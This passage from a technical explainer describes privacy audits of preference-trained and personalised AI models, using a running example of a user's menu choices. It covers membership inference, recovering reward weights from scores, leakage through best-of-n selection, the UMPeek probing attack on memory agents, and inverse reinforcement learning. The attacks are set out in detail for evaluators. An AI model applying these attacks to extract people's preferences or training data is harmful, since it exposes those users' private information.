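| Comparison | Margin in the target model | Average without the record | Average with the record | Verdict at a threshold of 1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Member | about 2 |
| Hotel | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Not a member | about 85 |

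Models trained without the menu comparison already favour the menu she chose, so her choice was easy to guess without her data, and the margin of 2.0 is weak evidence that the target trained on it. An observer who was 50% sure that the comparison was used in training ends up about 66% sure. Her choice of hotel was unusual and hard to guess without her data, since models trained without it predict the opposite. Even a small positive margin therefore suggests that the target trained on it, and the same observer ends up about 99% sure.

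The procedure takes a lot of computation. An evaluator can reduce the work by training each shadow model on a random half of the records, so that the same models can be used for the whole audit. The *offline* version trains only models that lack the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them. *RecPS* (2025), which scores privacy risks in recommender systems, uses this version and describes it as needing less computation but being slightly less accurate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, by Dodd, Krčo and colleagues, says the best attacks need tens to hundreds of extra models. It proposes estimating a model's overall vulnerability to LiRA from its losses on training and test data alone, which takes far less computation for a developer who has both. This estimate won't identify the people most at risk.

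When a tester can train only a few reference models, the better attack depends on how many there are. An alternative to LiRA called RMIA compares the record with other samples from the population as well as with reference models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared the two attacks on language models. LiRA did better with one or two reference models, RMIA with 4 to 16, and LiRA again with more than 16.

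*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* applies this approach to preference data with LiRA-J, a variant of LiRA for comparisons. Its abstract reports privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families, compares the most common post-training methods, and examines regularisation, which discourages overfitting, as one factor affecting the risk. The abstract gives no error rates and doesn't rank the methods, so it supports the general concern about preference data but can't be used to check the gap that Feng and colleagues measured between DPO and PPO.

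### Pooling one person's comparisons

An observer who wants to know whether Nadia took part can use *user inference*, which combines evidence from many samples of one person's data instead of relying on one click. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2023) developed the method for models fine-tuned on text that many people had written. The observer takes a few texts by one person, computes the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for each, and averages the results. These texts need not be in the training data, because a person's other writing can be similar enough in style or subject matter. Kandpal and colleagues found that the most exposed people were those whose data differed from everyone else's and those who contributed a lot of it. Capping the number of samples per person reduced the exposure.

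The same averaging applies to DPO margins or LiRA scores. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and each person's scores are independent, averaging n of them multiplies the separation between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, by √n. An AUROC of 0.60 for one comparison becomes about 0.87 for twenty. An AUROC of 0.52, like those of the PPO policies, would become about 0.59 for twenty comparisons and 0.69 for a hundred, if it reflects a real signal and not sampling error.

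However, one person's comparisons are rarely independent. Omar, who never gave feedback, may share the majority's taste in almost everything. A model trained on other people's comparisons will then give most of his choices a large positive margin, and averaging over more of them will make him look more like a member. The evaluator should measure the false positive rate across a set of non-member *people* with similar numbers of comparisons. LiRA's baselines also help, because models trained without Omar's data would show the same large margins.

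### Verifiable rewards and robot demonstrations

Many recent language models are trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer. Training then reinforces the solutions that pass. This process uses no human choices, so a membership test on such a model can show only whether a prompt was in the training set. The results of these tests are still relevant to PPO, because in both methods the policy learns from its own responses rather than from fixed text.

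Tests that score fixed text do poorly here. Dai and colleagues mixed 64 known mathematics problems (members) into 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64 as non-members. A test based on the model's loss reached an AUROC of 0.908 after ordinary supervised training on written solutions, but stayed at 0.494 after training with verifiable rewards, which changed the loss on those solutions by the same amount for both groups. The model's accuracy distinguished the groups a little better. It rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members, leaving a gap of about 8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16).

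*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on such changes in behaviour. The test samples several responses to a prompt from the models before and after training, and measures how often each model succeeds and how far the word probabilities have moved. A classifier trained on prompts known to be in or out of the training set then uses these measurements to predict membership. On mathematics problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across two model sizes and two training algorithms. None of the 13 text-scoring tests tried in the paper exceeded 0.65, even on the model's own responses.

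The signal came mostly from problems the model was still improving on, where AUROC reached 0.77 to 0.94. AUROC was close to chance for problems the model already solved every time before training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test found between 7% and 15% of members. That breakdown covered only 508 prompts, so a rate of 0.1% means the test raised no false alarms at all, and the true false positive rate could be several times higher.

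These findings suggest that the low PPO scores, such as the AUROC of 0.52, show only that one kind of trace is missing. PREMIA checks for traces in the probabilities of two fixed responses, and a PPO policy never trains on those responses during the reinforcement stage. A test of how the policy's own menus changed might still detect which prompts were used in that stage, though it would need a reward model or some other way to score menus in place of the answer checker. Finding Nadia's prompt this way wouldn't reveal which menu she chose.

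The signal can become strong when a robot model imitates a small set of human demonstrations. A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such models on half of the demonstrations in each of four simulated benchmarks and held back the other half. For the model OpenVLA, that left only about 190 to 226 demonstrations per benchmark for training.

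An observer who had a recorded step and could see the robot's response to the same image and instruction could test whether the step was used in training by measuring how far the robot's movement was from the recorded one. This test, which didn't use the model's internal probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π0-fast, the other main model. Pooling also helped here. In a separate test on OpenVLA, based on the probability of the recorded movement, the AUROC rose from 0.81 for a single step to more than 0.999 for a whole demonstration.

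For OpenVLA, an observer who didn't know the recorded movements could still distinguish demonstrations used in training from others almost perfectly, based on how smoothly the robot moved when given a demonstration's images and instruction. The same smoothness test averaged only about 0.61 on π0-fast. A test based on the model's confidence fell to chance for OpenVLA when Peng and colleagues replaced the original instruction with a generic question.

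The leak appeared early and grew as the robot got better at its task. For OpenVLA on one benchmark, the AUROC of the movement test was 0.50 before training, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000, while the success rate rose from 60% at 1,000 steps to around 70% later. Stopping early would therefore have reduced exposure but also performance. Demonstrations, like comparisons, record how a person likes something done, such as how she sets her table. An agent that learns Nadia's habits from a few hundred recordings is more like these robots than like a language model trained on 80,000 Stack Exchange comparisons.

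### How reliable a result is

Membership inference has worked poorly on language models that have only been through *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Feng and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute this to the volume of text, which makes members hard to distinguish from similar non-members, and to the model training on most of it only about once. Weak attacks were another possible reason, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scaled LiRA up to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

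Preference training, by contrast, typically makes several passes over a much smaller dataset, so the low scores for pretrained models are consistent with the 0.93 for Mistral-7B after DPO. An evaluator can't assume that a result from one stage of training holds for another, and has to test the stage that included the users' comparisons.

Hayes and colleagues also found that, because training is random, many of the attack's decisions about individual records changed so much between runs that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, even when the overall AUROC was clearly above 0.5. An audit might flag Nadia after one training run and clear her after the next, with the same data and settings, even if the attack's average performance over all records stays stable.

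Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness under conditions closer to ordinary practice in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. The sets of records that LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates reproduced poorly across runs. The ranking of records by score was more stable, but most of its instability was at the extreme top, where an accuser would look. They recommend using LiRA to rank records by risk, not to pick out a small set of exposed people from a single run. An evaluator can follow this advice by training several target models with different random seeds and reporting how often each person ranks near the top.

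Jebreel and colleagues also argue that earlier work overstated LiRA's power by testing it on models that were too confident about their training data. When developers used standard measures against overfitting, or started from an already trained model, most of the attack's advantage disappeared without any loss of model accuracy. The share of flagged records that were true members also fell substantially when the attacker had to set the threshold with shadow models and members were rare in the population. But Liu and colleagues found that regularisation offered only limited protection in training with verifiable rewards. A developer who relies on regularisation has to repeat the audit with the regularised model.

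A low score can also mean that the attack was weak. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a test for fine-tuned language models that needs only two passes through a model per record and no shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. An evaluator who ran only the older test would have underestimated the leak by a factor of about eight. A developer who reports a low score should name the attacks used and, if the policy was trained with PPO, run at least one that uses the model's own responses.

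## Testing what reward scores reveal about one user

Developers build a personalised reward model to predict what one person likes, so its scores bear more directly on that person's preferences than a membership test does. An observer who can read the scores may learn how Nadia weighs wine against price without seeing her comparisons.

### Where each design stores preferences

Developers have four common ways of making the personal reward r(x, y, u) depend on the user u.

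| Design | Where the user's preferences are | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights over shared features | A short list of numbers, w_u | The list, or enough scores to solve for it |
| Shared network that takes a user embedding as input | The embedding, a learned list of numbers | The embedding, or the scores it produces |
| User-specific adapter | A file of extra parameters trained on her comparisons | The file, or the scores it produces |
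| Profile in the prompt | Text sent with each request | The prompt or a log of it |

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights over shared features. It learns a set of base reward functions and a common starting point, w_0, from many users. For a new user, it adjusts only the weights, using her few comparisons, so those weights contain everything that sets her apart. PAL, described in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), also gives each user weights, but they must be non-negative and add up to one, so each user is a mixture of typical preference profiles.

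The shared parts of the model also contain information about individual users. Cai and colleagues fit the base functions to the comparisons of all training users, and give extra weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. People with unusual tastes therefore have more influence on the shared model. It is an open question whether this makes them easier to detect.

Putting a new user's profile in the prompt keeps their preferences out of the model's weights. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on texts by 63 authors and tested it on other authors, giving it one or a few samples of each person's writing. Its weights contain nothing about the test authors, but whoever runs the model sees the samples. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) measured what a simulated provider could infer about users. The provider identified their attributes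 with 100% accuracy when the prompt included the full profile, compared with 55% from the question alone.

### What exact scores give away

With weights over shared features, the reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ lists d features of the response and w_u holds the user's weight for each. The gap between two scores for the same prompt is w_u multiplied by the difference in features, which gives one linear equation in d unknowns. If an observer collects d gaps whose feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, he can solve for w_u exactly.

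Suppose Nadia's model uses three features: wine, pork and price per head in tens of euros. The observer requests the scores for a plain menu and three variations on it.

| Variation | Wine | Pork | Price | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds wine and pork | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Adds wine, costs €10 more | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Adds pork, costs €10 more | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.8 |

Adding the three equations and halving the result gives the sum of the weights, −3.8. Subtracting each equation from that sum gives −0.3 for price, −1.5 for pork and −2.0 for wine. The observer can now predict the difference in score between any two menus without further access. A menu with wine would have to be about €67 cheaper per head before Nadia's model scored it above the same menu without wine, which looks more like a rule against alcohol than a mild dislike.

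Rounding the scores barely helps. If the system reports them to one decimal place, each gap is off by at most 0.1 and the wine weight by at most 0.15. In PAL, the weights add up to one, so the observer needs one fewer gap.

The weights can also reveal individual choices. Cai and colleagues start from w_0 and take a few gradient steps on the user's comparisons. Each step moves the weights towards the features of the response she preferred and away from those of the response she rejected, so

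w_u − w_0 = Σ c_i [φ(preferred_i) − φ(rejected_i)], with every c_i above zero.

An observer who knows w_0 and which pairs of menus Nadia saw can solve for the coefficients if the feature differences between the paired menus are linearly independent. If he guesses a choice the wrong way round, its coefficient comes out negative. With w_0 = (−0.2, −0.2, −0.3), her wine weight has fallen by 1.8 and her pork weight by 1.3. If she judged one pair that differed only in wine and another that differed only in pork, he can tell which menu she chose in each pair. If she judged more pairs than there are features, several sets of choices may fit.

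These results are derivations, and they depend on the observer knowing φ. A developer who publishes the shared model and keeps only the user weights private reveals φ. Adapters and embeddings usually affect the score non-linearly, so no similar query count applies to them. But an observer who can keep requesting scores doesn't need to recover the parameters, because he can have the model score any response that interests him.

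### When the observer sees only the winner

Many systems show which response won but hide the scores. In the example, the observer would learn only that all three variations lost to the plain menu. Nadia's weights fit that result, but so do weights of (1, −3, −2), which describe someone who likes wine and dislikes pork and high prices. The observer therefore couldn't tell whether Nadia avoids wine, although the three exact score gaps were enough to determine her weights.

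Showing only which response wins also hides the overall scale of the weights, since multiplying them all by ten never changes which response scores higher. But an observer who can choose the pairs can still learn the ratios between the weights. He can offer the wine menu at a discount and adjust the discount after each answer. If he knows that the discount at which Nadia's choice changes is between €0 and €100, ten answers narrow it to a range of about ten cents. Each choice between two menus gives him at most one bit of information, so hiding the scores slows him down but doesn't stop him.

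### Leakage through best-of-n selection

*Best-of-n selection* uses a reward model without training a policy against it. A language model generates n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. From each answer, the observer therefore learns that it scored at least as high as the other candidates. He usually can't see those candidates, but if he can run the same language model, he can find out what it produces without selection.

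Suppose half of the menus the model generates include wine, and the system picks the highest-scoring of eight candidates. If the user is indifferent to wine, half of the answers will include it. If the user's reward model always ranks menus with wine last, an answer will include wine only when all eight candidates do, which happens 0.4% of the time. Ten answers in a row without wine are therefore nearly 1,000 times as likely for the second user as for the first.

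Here, Nadia's preferences leak through the service she receives. Selection can also leak the data that trained the reward model, which *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) aims to limit. The paper's observer wants to know whether that data included a particular comparison. He writes prompts whose likely answers resemble the comparison's two responses, sends them repeatedly and counts which kind of answer comes back. Plain selection is vulnerable to this because a tiny change in score can make an answer that narrowly lost certain to win.

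### Adding noise to the selection

Jain and colleagues add independent random noise to every score before picking the highest. They call this PrivBoN. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, with scale

σ = 2Δ/ε.

Here Δ is the *sensitivity*, the most that any score can change when one unit of training data changes. By their theorem, each answer is then ε-differentially private with respect to the reward model's training data.

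The proof starts from the fact that, with Gumbel noise, the system picks candidate k with probability e^(r_k/σ) / Σ e^(r_j/σ). Changing one unit of data moves every score by at most Δ, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/σ), which equals e^(ε/2). The denominator changes by at most the same factor, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The proof requires that the candidates come from a language model that never trained on the protected data. If a developer fine-tuned that model on the same comparisons, the theorem doesn't cover what the model leaks.

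If Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, then σ = 0.2. If two candidates score 1.0 and 0.8, the gap equals the noise scale σ, and the better candidate wins about 73% of the time. Removing one person's comparison could at worst move both scores to 0.9, which would lower that rate to 50%. An observer who sees a single answer can't conclude much from that difference.

Repetition changes this. If the same two candidates come up 100 times, the better one wins about 73 times. An observer who knows σ can work backwards from that frequency to a gap of 0.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.12 to 0.30. Jain and colleagues write in their introduction that the guarantee holds regardless of the number of queries, but their analysis of deployment charges a budget for each one. By simple addition, 100 queries cost the following:

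| ε per query | Noise scale | Better candidate wins | Total ε after 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 73% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 50.2% | 1 |

A total of 100 gives no meaningful protection, and a total of 1 makes the selection hardly better than a coin flip. A developer who expects many queries can train the reward model privately instead. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) does this and treats best-of-n selection as post-processing, which adds no privacy loss however many answers the system gives.

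### When the noise costs nothing

Best-of-n selection with many candidates tends to pick responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Noise counteracts this, a second result that the paper's title refers to. As n grows, PrivBoN approaches the optimal policy that PPO and DPO aim for, with σ in place of β. Some noise would therefore be worth adding even where privacy is not a concern.

Jain and colleagues measure the cost as *inference-time regret*, the expected true reward lost on a prompt compared with a chosen target policy. Apart from a term that shrinks as n grows, their bound is proportional to

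σC + e²/σ + e√C,

where e is the reward model's typical error and C is the *coverage coefficient*, which grows as the target policy's responses become rarer under the language model. Too much noise inflates σC and too little inflates e²/σ. The best compromise is σ = e/√C. Privacy requires no more noise than this whenever

ε ≥ 2Δ√C/e.

For e = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8 per query. This formula assumes normally distributed errors. The bound can require many candidates, more than 10,000 in one typical setting. Nobody knows C in practice, so a developer can't check whether a given budget is above the threshold.

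Another difficulty is that Jain and colleagues didn't estimate sensitivity, which is how far one comparison can move a score. In their implementation, they set Δ to the reward model's whole range, which is safe but very cautious. If the true and learned rewards share that range, e can't exceed Δ and C is at least 1, so the threshold can't fall below 2 per query. With one of their reward models, the best possible response would beat the worst in only 60% of two-way contests under the noise for ε = 0.78, and in 98% under the noise for ε = 7.8.

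The same caution makes the guarantee broader than claimed. No change to the training data can move a score by more than its full range, so the guarantee holds even if the whole dataset is replaced. For a single answer, it would limit both how well an observer could tell Nadia's personal model from Omar's and how well the selection could serve either of them.

A second algorithm, PrivITP, separates the noise for privacy from the correction for reward errors. It computes a cut-off from one batch of candidates and adds normally distributed noise to it. It then goes through a fresh batch, adds noise to each score and accepts a candidate with a probability that rises the further its noisy score is above the cut-off. It returns the first candidate it accepts, and the privacy loss depends on how many it rejected. With a total privacy budget of 50, counting the actual loss instead of the worst case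 allowed about three times as many queries. However, a budget of 50 is too large to rule out near-certainty about a user's data. The published budgets also use δ = 0.01, which is far too high for a dataset of thousands of comparisons.

The experiments measured answer quality on mathematics and science questions with four existing reward models. The figures below show the percentage change in accuracy relative to the language model alone, with 4,096 candidates.

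| Language model, test and reward model | Plain best-of-n | PrivBoN | PrivITP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, Oasst | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, Llama | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500, Llama | +20.5 | +7.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU, Armo | +23.2 | +1.1 | +2.5 |

Noise improved results when selection was exploiting a weak reward model, but made them worse when plain selection worked well. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, PrivBoN's win rate was 1.3 to 4.4 points below that of plain selection. Jain and colleagues chose the noise scale that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, so these results don't show how much performance would drop under a privacy budget fixed in advance. The privacy guarantee is a theorem, and they didn't test it with an attack. Nobody has yet measured how much an observer could learn from plain best-of-n selection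 in practice.

### Attacks on related systems

There appears to be no published attack that recovers one user's weights from a personalised reward model's scores. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems and from agents with a memory. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier findings that user embeddings in recommender systems can leak private attributes, and adds that item embeddings can leak too, which can help re-identify users. A reward model's user embedding plays a similar role, but nobody has shown that it leaks as much.

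The most direct measurement is of *behavioural leakage*, the term *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) uses for essentially the same thing as leakage through service. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built an attack called UMPeek for an outsider who deals with someone's agent, such as a service provider. The outsider sends ordinary requests and sees only the agent's replies and visible actions.

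UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open. If Nadia's agent picks a restaurant without pork when nobody mentioned food rules, the attack records a hypothesis about why. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries another task, such as ordering catering, where a competing explanation would predict a different choice. It keeps the hypothesis only if the agent's behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it.

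Li and colleagues tested the UMPeek attack on four benchmarks with three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the attack's claims that were correct with the share of the hidden facts it found. UMPeek scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven older attacks. The choice of questions mattered most. On a balanced subset, adaptive questions scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed list of about the same length, and the first reply alone yielded almost nothing.

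The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests per target, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. The test used only 20 synthetic targets per service, all facts that the service was known to have retained. On Google's service, the attack's confidence intervals overlapped those of other attacks. These services stored memories and profiles instead of reward weights, so the results support the general claim that personalised choices reveal preferences, but don't show how accurately anyone could reconstruct w_u.

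An evaluator can measure that directly, using simulated users whose weights are known, or volunteers. The evaluator collects as many scores or winners as the observer could, estimates the weights and predicts each user's choices on held-out pairs. These predictions have to beat those from w_0, which contains nothing about a user who took no part in the shared training. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which planted known preferences in comparison data to see whether an estimator could find them, points out that a score for matching users to their preferences depends partly on how different the planted users are from one another. Simulated users with opposite tastes will make any attack look strong, so the evaluator should also include users who differ as little as real customers do.

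## Testing whether observed actions reveal the reward function

An observer who can't read a reward model's scores can still watch what the agent does. If Nadia's agent turns down three menus and accepts the first one without wine, the restaurant has some evidence about the rewards behind those decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such evidence to estimate the whole reward function. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) used it in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* to test whether private training protects the rewards an agent learned from. They named the test the *reward reconstruction attack*.

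### Running the audit

The evaluator first writes down what the observer knows about the environment, because the method requires knowing which actions were available in each state and where each would have led. If a restaurant doesn't serve pork, an agent that never orders it there reveals nothing about whether its user avoids pork. Prakash and colleagues gave their observer complete knowledge of the environment and the entire policy. This is a sensible worst case, since a real restaurant knows only its own menus and sees only a few conversations.

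Next, the evaluator collects *trajectories*, which list each state the agent encountered and the action it took there. The agent's policy should stay fixed during collection. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for interpreting human behaviour assume a fixed policy, and studies an agent that is still learning. If Nadia's agent books two bad restaurants before it learns her taste, an observer who assumes a fixed policy will mistake those errors for her preferences.

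The evaluator then runs the algorithm on the trajectories and compares the recovered reward function with both the true one and a guess made without any trajectories. For a deployed agent, the true function can be the personal reward model the developer already holds. Otherwise, the evaluator can use simulated users or volunteers, as when testing reward scores.

### Two algorithms

The simpler algorithm assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a once in state s and following the observed policy π afterwards. If the observer knows the environment, every Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards R(s). He looks for the rewards that maximise

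Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

on condition that the observed action is never worse than an alternative and no reward exceeds a fixed size R_max. The first sum is the margin by which the observed action beats its closest rival, added up over all states. The second favours small rewards. Everything is linear once the minimum is written as a set of constraints, so a standard *linear programme* solves it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this maximum-margin idea to Ng and Russell, who proposed it in 2000 to select one reward function from the many that fit.

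The rule for selecting a reward function can affect the result more than the observed actions do. Suppose Nadia's agent faces a one-step choice among three menus and always takes the first. With λ below 0.5, the programme returns the rewards (R_max, −R_max, −R_max). With λ between 0.5 and 1, it returns (R_max, 0, 0), and with λ above 1, it returns zero for all three. In every case the two rejected menus get the same reward, even if Nadia prefers one to the other.

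*Maximum causal entropy* assumes instead that the agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes others. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, describe it as the most prominent method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Its model of the agent is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and s′ is the next state. This is the policy that maximises expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices.

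The observer guesses a reward function, computes the policy it implies and compares how often that policy and the real agent take each action. The observer then raises the reward of each action the agent takes more often than predicted, lowers the reward of each it takes less often, and repeats. Suppose an agent picks three menus 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. With all rewards starting at zero, the implied policy picks each menu a third of the time. Adding the difference between the observed and predicted frequencies changes the rewards to about 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Further steps bring them to 1, 0 and −1, at which point the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

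When there are many states, developers usually describe rewards by features, as in the three-feature menu model, and fit the reward weights so that the resulting behaviour has the same average features as the agent's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that matching these averages is enough to imitate the agent but doesn't uniquely determine the weights.

### What behaviour leaves open

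Those frequencies come from an agent that chooses each menu with probability proportional to exp(reward), where the true rewards for the three menus are 2, 1 and 0.

| Menu | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The observer takes the logarithm of each ratio and finds that log(0.665/0.245) and log(0.245/0.090) both equal 1, so menu B's reward is halfway between the other two. He can't recover the rewards' absolute level, which is why the algorithm ended at 1, 0 and −1. He also can't recover their scale unless he knows how random the agent is. An agent that chooses in proportion to exp(reward/β), with β = 2 and rewards of 4, 2 and 0, would have the same choice probabilities.

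An agent that always takes the best menu picks A every time, whether its rewards are (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) or (100, 99, 0). *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that such a policy reveals which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. Reducing an agent's randomness therefore hides more of its reward function from someone who only watches a fixed set of choices. It gives less protection against someone who can change the options, such as by adjusting the discount in the wine example.

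Decisions that affect later ones add another ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy of the random kind. In the notation above, with β for the randomness, they are

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V can be any function of the state. The observer can move reward from one step to the next without changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose the only thing to do at the end of one railway line is to visit a hospital. Ignoring discounting, a reward of 3 for the journey and 0 for the visit explains Nadia's bookings as well as 0 for the journey and 3 for the visit. The observer knows where she goes but not whether she likes trains or needs treatment.

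Changing the environment can settle the question. If the hospital opens a branch near her home and the agent starts booking appointments there, the reward must come from the visit. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. An observer therefore learns more by following the same agent through many shops, cities and seasons than by watching it repeat a single task.

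Chirra and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity does little to protect a user within a single environment. If the agent's policy has the exponential form and the observer knows it exactly, maximum causal entropy recovers a reward function that ranks all possible policies in the true order. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect what Nadia would choose in that environment, though it matters if the secret is her reason for choosing or if the observer wants to predict her choices in another environment.

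An evaluator can report the ambiguity by using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates it from the trajectories. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method but keeps only the most probable function. The full posterior is more useful for a privacy audit. It might give the hospital explanation a probability of 60%, up from 5% before the observations, which a single best estimate would not show.

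### How many observations the estimate needs

The observer sees choices, not probabilities, and has to estimate one from the other. After n independent choices, the estimated gap between two menus with probabilities p and q has a standard error of about √[(1/p + 1/q)/n]. For the three menus, where both true gaps are 1, the 95% margins of error are as follows:

| Choices observed | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
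|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.73 | ±1.21 |
| 100 | ±0.46 | ±0.76 |
| 1,500 | ±0.12 | ±0.20 |

Learning the order takes far fewer choices. After about 40, the observer will see B more often than C roughly 95% of the time. If the secret is whether Nadia dislikes one option more than another, a month of an agent's bookings may be enough to reveal it, though learning the size of the gap could take years.

An observer needs to see more choices to infer the rewards of a more decisive agent. With the same rewards and β = 0.25, the agent chooses menu C only about once in 3,000 choices, so the observer may never find out how C compares with B. The attack is faster if the reward function is built from a few features. If every menu without wine is evidence about the same wine weight, the observer can pool choices across restaurants.

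In longer tasks, the states the agent rarely visits limit the estimate, and successive steps aren't independent. The observer also has to infer a reward from an estimated policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives finite-sample guarantees for one such procedure and warns that errors in the policy carry over into the reward. Chirra and colleagues give a cruder bound. With n demonstrations, the probability of an error larger than η in the recovered distribution over policies is of the order of e^(|Π| − nη²), where |Π| is the number of possible policies. A 5×5 grid with four actions has about 10¹⁵ policies, even counting only deterministic ones, so the bound is useful only with more demonstrations than anyone could collect. An evaluator has to measure the error at several sample sizes instead.

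### Measuring how close the reconstruction is

The distance between the true and reconstructed rewards can be a misleading measure of privacy. The table below compares four possible reconstructions with the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a single choice. The second column gives the straight-line (L2) distance. The third gives the same distance after dividing each list of rewards by its L2 norm, which removes differences in scale.

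| Recovered rewards | Distance | Distance after scaling | EPIC distance | Same best policy | Same order of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 12, 11, 10 | 17.3 | 0.60 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| 1.4, 1.6, 0 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.31 | No | No |

The reconstruction with the smallest raw distance is the only one that gets Nadia's favourite wrong. Scaling corrects the distance for the first row but not for the second, where every reward is 10 too high. An evaluator who relied on the scaled distance would conclude that the second reconstruction reveals the least about Nadia's preferences of the four, though it predicts every choice she would make.

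The *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) avoids this. It converts each reward function to a standard form, which removes differences that come only from moving reward between steps. It then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised functions. The result is 0 for functions that differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, and 1 for exact opposites. The distance depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each situation, and the table uses equal weights for the three menus.

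Chirra and colleagues also use two yes-or-no standards. A recovered function meets the weaker one if it has the same best policies as the true function. It meets the stronger one if it ranks all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random. The third row fails the stronger standard because tossing a coin between A and C is exactly as good as always taking B under the true rewards, but much worse with rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0. The observer can use a reconstruction that meets only the weaker standard to predict what Nadia will do when she can have her first choice, but he also needs the order to predict her compromises.

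Researchers also use the *rollout method*, which trains a new policy on the recovered rewards and measures how well that policy performs under the true rewards. This shows whether an observer could imitate the agent, but not whether the observer knows why the agent acts as it does.

None of these measures is specific to a particular secret, and a good average over hundreds of states can include a perfect reconstruction of the one that matters. If Nadia wants to hide that she never drinks, the evaluator should also report how often the recovered function gives wine a strongly negative weight, both for users who avoid it and for users who don't.

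### The FrozenLake experiment

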